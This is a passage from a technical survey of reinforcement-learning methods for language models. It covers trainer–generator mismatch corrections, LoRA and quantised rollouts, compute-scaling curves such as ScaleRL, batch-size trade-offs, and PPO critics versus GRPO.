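*Masking* sets the weight of a token with an extreme ratio to zero. IcePop treats the two factors of the ratio separately, using masking for the mismatch and PPO's ordinary clip for changes in the policy. This is sensible because a large numerical disagreement is a reason to distrust a token, while a large policy change may result from learning. However, masking also discards any useful training signal from the token.

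Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin proposed in September 2026, targets a systematic error they call *drift*. In the earlier example, the training software gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.40. Suppose the generation software gives it 0.42 and both answers earn a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, so the average update should be zero. But a "Canberra" rollout pushes the log-odds up by 0.6 and a "Sydney" rollout pushes them down by 0.4, which gives an average of

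$$0.42\times0.6-0.58\times0.4=0.02$$

The update moves the policy towards the generator. After the next weight transfer, the generator may again be 0.02 higher than the policy, so the policy keeps moving in the same direction. A fixed target wouldn't cause this feedback, which explains why supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers can be stable even though the two models differ far more than the policy and generator do.

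In general, let $s$ be the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability in the trainer, and $\bar s$ its average over the generator's choices. The average update at a given point in the text is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[Rs]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\,\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Score centering replaces $s$ with $s-\bar s$. In the example, the pushes become +0.58 and −0.42, which average to exactly zero over the generator's choices. GRPO's group mean doesn't achieve this, because it makes the advantages average to zero over complete answers, while a partial answer that is going well still has a positive expected advantage.

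Calculating $\bar s$ exactly requires the generator's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes about 20 terabytes to store for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens each. Marek and Ryabinin keep only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimate the rest from the trainer. This approximation matched the exact method in their tests and added less than 1% to the running time.

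The comparison used Countdown, a number puzzle, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters. With the most noise added to the generator's weights, training remained stable only with score centering, alone or combined with truncation or masking. When the generator received new weights only every 64 steps, the combinations also beat score centering alone. Score centering still measures the signal under the generator's probabilities, so it doesn't fully correct for a large change in the policy.

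| Remedy | Effect on the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Identical batch-invariant code and number format | Removes the numerical mismatch |
| Replaying the generator's expert choices | Removes differences in routing only |
| FP16 instead of BF16 | Reduces the numerical mismatch |
| Truncated importance sampling | Leaves it in place and limits large weights |
| Masking, including IcePop | Leaves it in place and drops extreme tokens |
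| Score centering | Leaves it in place and cancels the drift |

Marek and Ryabinin used severe mismatch and short answers because the best methods gave almost the same results when the mismatch was mild. They expect drift to accumulate in longer runs, but these experiments don't show that score centering is better in those runs.

### Low-rank adapters

The memory needed for training can also fall a great deal. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$:

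$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a *rank* of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they contain only 131,000 weights.

By the earlier estimate, the trained state of an 8-billion-parameter policy takes 128 GB. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 16 GB and an adapter of 40 million parameters takes 0.64 GB, about 17 GB in total. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, so a KL penalty needs no separate reference model. Updating the generators is also easier, because it means sending an 80 MB adapter in 16-bit numbers instead of the full 16 GB model. However, training still stores activations and generation still runs the whole model, so LoRA saves much less time than memory.

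*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that small adapters suit reinforcement learning because rewards carry little information. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per answer, so the 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's training would provide at most 5.3 million bits, much less than 40 million parameters can store. An adapter is therefore plausibly large enough, but training it may not find weights as good as those from full fine-tuning.

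### Quantised rollouts

*Quantisation* stores numbers with fewer bits. Eight-bit weights take half the memory of 16-bit weights, and quantising the attention cache leaves room to generate more answers at once. Generation can also be faster because there is less data to read. But if only the generator uses the lower-precision numbers, its numerical mismatch with the trainer grows.

Marek and Ryabinin tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The trainer stayed in BF16. The table gives the accuracy during training:

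| Generator | No correction | Masking | Truncation | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 58% | about the same | about the same | about the same |
| Attention cache reduced to 4-bit floating point | collapsed within 200 steps | collapsed late | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit integer cache | below 5% | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

FP8 generation therefore needed no correction over these 800 steps, but the most aggressive setting performed badly even with the best correction. This may be partly because the quantised model writes worse answers, which correcting the gradient can't fix.

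Other results differ on how safe low precision is. Marek and Ryabinin cite one group that found FP8 generation stable with a simple token-level correction, and a Microsoft team whose runs diverged even though it used BF16 and tried to minimise the mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin suggest that run length explains the difference, since a small drift takes longer to cause a collapse.

Using the same quantised weights for generation and training avoids much of the mismatch. QeRL (2025) does this by training LoRA adapters on top of 4-bit weights. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model then take about 16 GB instead of 64 GB, not counting the small scaling factors that 4-bit formats need.

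## Comparing methods by their compute curves (2025–2026)

Most of the methods in the last two sections were compared with others at a single training length. DAPO and CISPO, for instance, each matched or beat another method in half as many steps. Such results don't show which method would lead after ten times as much training. One method may learn quickly and then level off while a slower one keeps improving, and a team that can run only a short test will then choose the wrong one for its long run.

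*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve to each method's scores. The fit gives separate estimates of how fast a method improves and of its *ceiling*, the score it approaches with unlimited compute. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

### A curve with a ceiling

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, and $R(C)$ is the share of correct answers to held-out questions. The score starts at $R_0$ and approaches the ceiling $A$. After $C_{\text{mid}}$ GPU-hours, it is halfway between the two. The exponent $B$ sets how steeply the score rises around that midpoint.

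The table compares two recipes that start at 0.20 and have a $B$ of 2. The slow one has a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 0.61, the value Khatri and colleagues found for their recipe. The fast one has a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 0.50. All these numbers except 0.61 are invented.

| GPU-hours | Slow recipe, share of its gain | Slow recipe, score | Fast recipe, score |
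|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| 4,000 | 50% | 0.405 | 0.440 |
| 8,000 | 80% | 0.528 | 0.482 |
| 16,000 | 94% | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32,000 | 98% | 0.604 | 0.499 |

At 8,000 hours, for example, the slow recipe scores 0.20 + 0.41/(1 + 0.25) = 0.528. The fast recipe leads until about 5,400 hours.

Khatri and colleagues use $B$ to compare the efficiency of runs with similar ceilings, but a higher $B$ doesn't improve the score at every compute budget. With a $B$ of 3, the slow recipe would score 0.604 at 16,000 hours but only 0.246 at 2,000.

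The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass over the questions, when scores rise almost in a straight line. Pre-training studies usually fit a power law, but it predicted badly here. A power law fitted to hours 1,500 to 50,000 of the largest run gave a ceiling of 1.0, and one fitted from hour 5,000 gave 0.74. The curve above gave 0.645 for both ranges. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a power law, but across models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, while Khatri and colleagues describe one model on one set of questions. When compute is far above the midpoint, the two curves have almost the same shape.

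### What moved the ceiling

The policy was an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate written-out reasoning. The team held out 1,000 of 53,000 mathematics questions and trained the policy on the rest, using a program to check the final answers. Each update used 768 answers, 16 for each of 48 questions. Every 100 updates, the policy answered each held-out question 16 times.

Khatri and colleagues started from a baseline of GRPO with DAPO's higher upper clip and no KL penalty. They first changed one design choice at a time in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, which they extended where training stayed stable. They then combined the best choices into a recipe, *ScaleRL*, and reverted them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

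| Choice in ScaleRL | Effect on the baseline | Effect of undoing it in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| PipelineRL instead of large batches split into minibatches | Similar ceiling, reached much sooner | Similar ceiling, less efficient |
| CISPO loss instead of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, less efficient |
| 32-bit numbers (FP32) in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |
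| Leaving out groups whose answers all get the same reward | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, less efficient |
| Averaging the loss over all the tokens for a question | Highest ceiling of three options | Similar ceiling, less efficient |
| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation | About the same as the alternatives | Similar ceiling |

The paper contradicts itself on whether the choice of asynchronous set-up affects the performance ceiling. Its main text reports similar ceilings for PipelineRL and split batches, while an appendix lists this choice among the few that shift the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' ICLR 2026 slides list PipelineRL under efficiency, which fits the 16,000-hour runs better. Letting the trainer get up to four updates ahead of the generators worked as well as letting it get up to eight ahead.

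ScaleRL drops groups of answers that all receive the same reward but, unlike DAPO, doesn't generate more answers to refill the batch. It also permanently removes a question once the policy gets it right at least 90% of the time, which raised the baseline's performance ceiling.

The last row of the table is relevant to the dispute between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's or by neither gave similar curves. The choice greatly changes the weight of individual questions, but it made little difference to the final score.

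Answers that reached the length limit were a bigger problem. At 768 answers per update, training typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers reached the limit. ScaleRL therefore interrupts long reasoning with a fixed sentence telling the model that its time is up. Replacing this with DAPO's length penalty brought no improvement.

### Why DAPO's ceiling moved

On the baseline, CISPO and GSPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO. But when Khatri and colleagues put the DAPO loss back into the full ScaleRL recipe, the ceiling stayed about the same and $B$ fell from 2.01 to 1.77. If the two runs had the same midpoint, the DAPO run would need only about 22% more compute to reach 95% of its total gain.

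The most plausible explanation is numerical precision, since only the second comparison of losses used FP32 in the final layer. DAPO clips the importance ratio, which also includes the mismatch between the generation and training software. FP32 in the final layer reduces that mismatch, and Khatri and colleagues report that it greatly helps the GRPO and DAPO losses.

The early ceilings are also less certain. The baseline became unstable at around 3,500 GPU-hours, and the fits start at 1,500, so its ceiling was estimated from fewer than 20 evaluations. Tuning also affects the ceiling. Raising DAPO's upper clip limit first raised its ceiling and then lowered it. CISPO gave about the same results with limits of 4, 5 and 8.

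No run separates these explanations. Doing so would require a run with both the DAPO loss and a 16-bit final layer in an otherwise complete recipe. Without that run, it is safer to treat the ceiling as a property of the whole recipe than to credit CISPO with raising it. According to the slides, longer training can't fix a recipe with a low ceiling, but the second round of runs suggests that other changes can raise the ceiling, even with the same loss.

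CISPO still has practical advantages. It needs less tuning than DAPO, and GSPO runs diverged several times. Going back to an earlier checkpoint recovered the GSPO runs with the 8-billion-parameter model but not those with Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. FP32 also improved ScaleRL's results on Scout, so a component that seems unnecessary in a small model may matter in a larger one.

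### Longer runs and higher ceilings

With ScaleRL in place, larger changes to the set-up did move the ceiling:

| ScaleRL run | Midpoint, GPU-hours | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 768 answers per update, limit of 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 512 answers per update | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| 2,048 answers per update | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Limit of 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
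| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

(The paper once describes the larger batch as 2,048 prompts, but its other figures imply 2,048 answers.)

The larger batch and the longer limit each raised the curve's ceiling by 0.035 but moved its midpoint to more than four times as many GPU-hours. Someone who tested them for only a few thousand GPU-hours would reject both. Scout passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the smaller model used.

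The largest test of the method was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours with the 8-billion-parameter model and the larger batch. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the later scores followed the prediction closely. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000 hours.

Doubling the run from 50,000 to 100,000 hours is only a mild test of the fitted curve, because the fit implies that the policy had already made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. If the policy started from a score of 0.20, the predicted rise is only from about 0.61 to 0.63, so predicting no change would have been almost as accurate. The run is better evidence that ScaleRL is stable, since it trained for 7,400 updates without collapsing, while a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

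### Where the curve is a poor guide

Three repeated ScaleRL runs gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 either way, so Khatri and colleagues use an error margin of 0.02. The gains of 0.035 from a larger batch and longer answers are therefore probably real, but the difference between 512 and 768 answers isn't meaningful. The margin comes from one stable recipe, and less stable recipes probably have more uncertain ceilings.

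A fit also needs a run that is long enough and doesn't collapse. Most runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cover only the early part of the curve, so the paper compares scores at a chosen amount of compute instead of comparing ceilings. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the best score reached as the ceiling when the curve doesn't fit an unstable run. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) treats fitted curves as a useful extra measure but no substitute for long runs, which seems about right.

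The held-out questions come from the same collection as the training questions, so a high ceiling doesn't guarantee better results elsewhere. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the validation score was still rising. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics one improved while the other got worse. How well their fitted curves predicted later scores depended on the mix of training data and the field tested.

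Nearly all of Khatri and colleagues' runs used only mathematics, although one that added programming gave similarly regular curves. None used a learned reward model. This matters for domain rewards because the fitted curve can only rise, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold scores rose and then fell. A team training on a learned reward could fit the curve closely to the proxy score and miss the decline. The team would need to fit it to a trusted score instead, but even then the curve could not describe the decline once over-optimisation began.

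### Dividing a budget between answers and updates

Developers also have to decide how to spend the compute they have. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure a budget by the total number of rollouts $N$:

$$N=P\times k\times M$$

where $P$ is the number of questions per update, $k$ the number of answers per question and $M$ the number of updates. With 32 questions per update, a budget of about a million rollouts allows 4,096 updates with groups of 8 answers, or 64 updates with groups of 512.

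In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the best group size grew with the compute budget up to a limit. Models trained with small groups learned faster at first but levelled off sooner. On easier questions, which the starting model got right 30% to 60% of the time, the best size rose to 512, and larger groups, up to 2,048, brought no further gain. With 500 training questions instead of 6,000, the limit fell to 256 because the policy began to overfit. The limit was also lower on hard questions, where large groups use much of the compute on problems the policy never solves.

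Larger groups mainly make the policy more reliable on easy questions, so that all four attempts at a question succeed. On hard questions, they mainly increase the number solved at least once in four attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to less *interference*, in which learning one question makes the policy worse at another. Progress was also more even across questions with larger groups.

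The same study provides evidence on the KL penalty, whose effect the DAPO and Dr. GRPO papers hadn't measured. On easy questions, combining a KL penalty with an entropy bonus gave the best reward. On hard ones, the combination made training unstable, and removing both terms worked better. This suggests that one rule won't suit every set of questions, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

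Khatri and colleagues found little difference between group sizes of 8, 16, 24 and 32 answers per question. This does not necessarily contradict the importance of group size, because they tested a narrow range and kept the total number of answers per update fixed. They also expected clearer differences with batches above about 2,000 answers, and many of Cheng, Xie and colleagues' runs used batches that large.

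### When larger batches save time

A larger batch uses the generation hardware better, but it may need more answers to reach the same score. It therefore saves time only if the number of answers processed per hour grows by a larger factor than the number of answers needed (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*).

They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen mixture-of-experts model with GRPO on fixed hardware, with 8 answers per question and one update per batch. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, except in the last row. The target was 77% on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025.

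| Questions per update | Answers needed | Relative speed, answers per hour | Hours to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 102,000 | 0.73 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 123,000 | 1.00 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 123,000 | 1.25 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 123,000 | 1.36 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 123,000 | 1.41 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 197,000 | 1.30 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 197,000 | 1.36 | 14.0 |
| 256, learning rate unchanged | 205,000 | 1.17 | 16.9 |

Going from 128 questions to 1,024 cut training time by 29%. At 2,048, the policy needed 60% more answers but processed only 30% more per hour, so training took longer. The middle rows have identical counts partly because the runs' shared checkpoints are about 40,000 answers apart and the 256-question run is counted as reaching the target at 76.7%. The difference of about 20,000 answers between 64 and 128 questions is therefore too small to mean much, but the increase of 74,000 at 2,048 questions is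 well above the checkpoint spacing.

As the last row shows, comparing batch sizes can mislead if the learning rate isn't adjusted to match. Doubling the batch made training 42% slower when the learning rate was left unchanged, but 20% faster when it was adjusted. Khatri and colleagues give a single learning rate and no rule for changing it with the batch size. If they left it unchanged, part of the larger batch's slow start in their study may have come from steps that were too small.

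Cheng, Xie and colleagues also found that the square-root rule worked better than a constant learning rate or one proportional to the batch size. Li, Wang and colleagues found that training on 128 questions with 8 answers each gave similar results to training on 64 questions with 16 answers each. So at moderate sizes, the total number of answers matters more than how they are divided among questions, as in Khatri and colleagues' runs. Khatri and colleagues, like Cheng, Xie and colleagues, found that larger compute budgets favour larger batches.

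The square-root rule works less well when each batch serves for several updates, as in DAPO. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight updates per batch and found that the number of answers needed to reach a target roughly followed

$$N(B)=N_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{B^*}\right)$$

where $B$ now stands for the number of answers per batch and $B^*$ is a *critical batch size*. The critical size fell from about 9,000 to 2,000 as the learning rate rose tenfold. At 9,000, a batch of 4,096 needs about 1.4 times as many answers as one of 512, and at 2,000 it needs 2.4 times as many. The explanation they offer is that a larger batch takes fewer but longer steps, and a long step in a straight line makes less progress when the best direction changes along the way.

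Without clipping, runs with batch sizes of 512 and 4,096 both failed after 30,000 to 50,000 answers, even though the small-batch run had made 648 updates by then and the large-batch run at most 80. Clipping delayed the failure, especially for large batches. A wider clipping range sped up learning at first, but performance later declined, and one of two runs collapsed. This fits Khatri and colleagues' finding that DAPO's performance ceiling falls again if the upper clipping limit is too loose.

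Li, Quan and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small batch and switching to a large one before the small batch fails. In their test, they used batches of 512 answers for the first 24,600 answers, then batches of 4,096 or 8,192. The results came close to those of the best fixed batch size. Three quarters of the answers came from the large batches, where text generation is more efficient. The test used only mathematics, a small model and two runs per schedule. It measured progress per answer, so the saving in hours is still an estimate.

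## When a critic is worth its cost (2025–2026)

After DeepSeek released R1, most open-source projects dropped the critic to save memory and avoid its unreliable predictions. But GRPO has two drawbacks. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a sound first step is penalized as much as the mistake that ruined the answer. It also samples several answers to each prompt, and the trainer can't compare them until the slowest one finishes. Both drawbacks matter more for an agent that takes dozens of steps than for a model that answers one question.

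### Why PPO failed on long answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a model on long mathematical reasoning with PPO's usual settings. Its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell from the start. The reward came from a program that checks the final answer and doesn't favour short responses, so they looked for the problem in the advantages.

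The critic had started as a copy of a reward model, which gives lower scores to less complete answers. Used as a critic, it predicts a slightly higher reward after each new token, whatever the token is. Generalised advantage estimation adds the remaining rises, discounted by λ, to each token's advantage, so earlier tokens get a larger bonus. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token and λ is 0.95, a token near the start of a long answer gets a bonus of 0.20, while one with ten rises left gets 0.08. Yuan and colleagues blame this bias for the shrinking answers. To correct it, they pretrain the critic before the policy's first update by sampling answers from the fixed policy and training the critic to predict their final rewards.

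The second fault was that at λ = 0.95, almost none of the final reward reached the early tokens of a long answer. The critic's training targets used the same λ, so for most of a long answer the critic was learning from its own earlier predictions. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for these targets and kept 0.95 for the policy, where a lower λ reduces noise. With both faults fixed, PPO's score on AIME problems rose from 5.6% to 49.0%.

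They also claim that using any critic adds no bias to the policy's update. Their formula supports this only at λ = 1, because at lower values the critic's errors still bias the update.

### Matching λ to the length of the answer

*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, replaces the policy's fixed λ with one that depends on the number of tokens $l$:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The weights that GAE gives to successive surprises add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is now $\alpha l$, so the estimate covers more tokens in longer answers. In the estimate for the first token, the final surprise has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the answer's length. With $\alpha=0.5$, λ is 0.98 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000. The weight is between 0.13 and 0.14 in both cases.

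VAPO brought Qwen2.5-32B to 60.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO, and none of its repeated runs crashed. VAPO kept DAPO's higher upper clip and group sampling but also added a loss for imitating correct answers, so the ten-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the critic alone.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used plain PPO with λ set to 1, a rule-based reward and no KL penalty. Starting from the same base model as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run, it scored higher on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond in a tenth of the training steps. This agrees with DeepSeek's small comparison, in which PPO nearly matched GRPO once λ was 1. Much of PPO's poor reputation on long answers seems to come from a default λ that developers carried over from simulated robots and Atari games.

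### One rollout per prompt

Training agents provided another reason to bring back the critic. Agents' rollouts vary greatly in length, and in an asynchronous system a finished rollout grows stale while it waits for the rest of its group. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) sample one rollout per prompt and train on it as soon as it finishes. Their method, SAO, needs a good critic because it has no other answers to the same prompt to compare that rollout with.

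SAO pretrains the critic on more data and updates it twice for every policy update. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, which had produced very large gradients. In a rollout with tool calls, the advantage calculation skips the tool's output and links the last token of one action to the first token of the next, because the policy didn't generate the text in between. Li, Wang and colleagues found that as the batch grew, the policy's gradient became smaller, while the critic's stayed about the same size and was noisier. This also suggests that the two networks may need different training schedules.

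SAO also masks tokens much as IcePop does, but bases the mask on the full ratio between the trainer's probability and the one the generator stored. To separate the effect of this masking from that of the critic, Hou and colleagues also added it to GRPO. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with Python, using 128 rollouts per update, spread over 128 prompts for SAO and 16 for GRPO.

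| Method | AIME 2025, % | BeyondAIME, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO, last valid score before collapse | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's masking | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO with one critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO with the whole critic trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of a prompt's last eight rewards in place of the critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

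The masking accounts for more of the improvement than the critic. It added 9.3 points to GRPO on AIME 2025, and switching to single rollouts with a critic added another 3.8. Training on single rollouts with only a running average as the baseline barely changed the model's starting score. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO with masking 27.0%, a difference of 14 problems. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so a gap of this size could partly be luck.

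A critic can also adapt when the reward changes. In a simulated writing service, Hou and colleagues switched the rewarded style twice, and SAO recovered faster than a method that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline. SAO was also used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

### Keeping the critic's errors out of the policy

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) used a deliberately easy test to look for the remaining faults. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should score nearly full marks. PPO collapsed even with λ at 1. Training became stable when they limited the change in each token's probability instead of the ratio, as described earlier for GRPO. Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, and they kept that setting to expose errors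 in the critic.

One error was easy to fix. A critic can normally output any number, even when the reward is always 0 or 1. If it predicts 1.3 and the answer is right, the advantage at λ = 1 is −0.3, and training discourages a perfect answer. Their method, BPCO, converts the critic's raw output $z$ into a prediction within the range of possible rewards:

$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\Big)$$

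BPCO also stops rescaling the advantages in each batch to unit variance. Once a policy solves nearly every problem, its advantages and updates should shrink towards zero, but rescaling can turn leftover errors of ±0.01 into advantages of ±1. On a larger dataset, where the policy still had much to learn, removing this step helped only a little.

The test also showed that *explained variance*, a common diagnostic, can be misleading. It is the share of the variation in the critic's targets that its predictions account for, with 1 as a perfect fit. When the targets used a λ of 0.99, explained variance quickly approached 1 because the critic was largely predicting its own earlier outputs, but training remained unstable. BPCO trains the critic on the actual rewards, as Yuan and colleagues did, which makes explained variance meaningful.

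Qi and colleagues then compared BPCO, using one answer per prompt, against Dr. GRPO, using 16, with the same total number of answers for each. BPCO did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,300 problems and with Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the two methods did about equally well with the base version of the larger model. When a language-model judge supplied the reward, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. The paper plots these gains as curves but doesn't give the numbers in the text, and the comparison leaves out the extra resources needed to train the critic.

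### Critics that see the answer

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy must not receive. In a Sudoku, an ordinary critic has to predict whether a half-filled grid can still lead to the solution, which means solving much of the puzzle. A critic that receives the completed grid only has to compare the two grids. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison call such a critic a *privileged value function* in *Le Critique* (2026).

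The policy gradient stays unbiased for the reason given in the first section, provided that λ is 1 and the extra information doesn't depend on the token being updated. A reference answer meets the second condition because it exists before the policy writes anything. Other answers to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it. Later tokens and test results from the answer that contains the token don't, because the token may have influenced them.

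Venkatraman and colleagues tested the idea at λ = 1 on a 4-billion-parameter model, with two or three seeds per task. The privileged critic led to the highest training reward in every setting. An ordinary critic did worse than GRPO's group mean on Sudoku and slightly worse on predicting a program's inputs and outputs. On the program task, the privileged critic saw only the three other answers in the group and their rewards, so the method can help even without a reference solution. These results too appear mainly as curves, which compare the methods at equal numbers of rollouts rather than equal compute.

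For cases where the critic may be poor, they propose a baseline called TETHER, which mixes the average of the other rewards with the critic's prediction:

$$b=(1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}}+\rho V$$

If the other answers average 0.25, the critic predicts 0.60 and ρ is 0.4, the baseline is 0.39. Training starts with ρ at 0. After each batch, the software moves ρ for the next batch towards the value that would have best predicted the rewards. TETHER beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and on formal proofs, matched it on the program task and did worse on Sudoku.

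They also found that small changes in λ matter even when it is very close to 1. On the reasoning puzzles, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly raised the reward. At that setting, the first token of an 8,192-token answer still receives about 40% of the final signal. DeepSeek compared only 0.95 and 1 on long answers, so it would have missed this.

### How batch size could decide the matter

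SAO used batches of 128 rollouts and VAPO batches of 512, and each was compared with GRPO at only one batch size. Batch size affects the comparison because a critic mainly serves to reduce gradient noise, which a larger batch also does, but a larger batch can't remove the bias from a critic's errors. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this argument as a formula.

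They compare the directions of gradients, since gradient length has little effect on the updates of optimisers such as AdamW. Let $g$ be the true policy gradient and $\mu$ the average of a method's estimates. The *alignment* $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $\mu$ and $g$, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. The *noise scale* $v$ is the variance of one rollout's gradient divided by $\|\mu\|^2$.

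Averaging $B$ rollouts divides the variance by $B$. The batch gradient then has an average squared length of $\|\mu\|^2(1+v/B)$, while its average component along $g$ is $c\|\mu\|$. Noise makes the estimate longer without taking it any further in the right direction. Dividing the component by the typical length gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B,g)]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+v/B}}$$

Suppose PPO has $c=0.6$ and $v=100$, while GRPO has $c=0.9$ and $v=1{,}000$. PPO's gradient is less noisy, but its average points further from the right direction.

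| Rollouts per update | PPO, expected cosine | GRPO, expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 620 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which they cross:

$$B^*=\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}^2v_{\text{GRPO}}-c_{\text{GRPO}}^2v_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}^2-c_{\text{PPO}}^2}=\frac{360-81}{0.81-0.36}=620$$

Relying less on the critic moves the crossover to larger batches. If a higher λ changed PPO's values to $c=0.85$ and $v=300$, GRPO would need about 5,500 rollouts per update to match PPO. Longer tasks can have a similar effect, because multiplying both noise scales by ten multiplies $B^*$ by ten. Wei and colleagues prove that, with a single reward between 0 and 1, the variance of the basic policy gradient grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. Because this is only an upper limit, longer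 tasks won't necessarily move the crossover.

### More than 1,200 training runs

Wei and colleagues tested the prediction with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of which used language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy loss and the same number of rollouts per update but computed advantages differently. PPO used VAPO's formula for λ with $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. At the start of a long rollout, these settings give the final reward a weight of nearly 0%, 14% and 51%, respectively.

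The runs that used the least compute trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and moving a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, and batches ranged from 4 to 65,536 rollouts. PPO led at the smallest batches in every setting except the five-action pendulum. At the largest batch, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. The three exceptions were all on HalfCheetah, where PPO versions that relied less on their critic could still lead. On the pendulum, GRPO first led the PPO version that relied most on its critic at a batch of 4 for 5-action episodes, 256 for 25-action episodes and 65,536 for 200-action episodes.

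The language-model results follow a similar pattern. In mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 10,000 problems, and its scores are averages over five benchmarks and three seeds. The terminal agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, ran commands in a sandbox until it submitted its work, which hidden tests then checked. Its scores are averages over two benchmarks.

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
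|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agent | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
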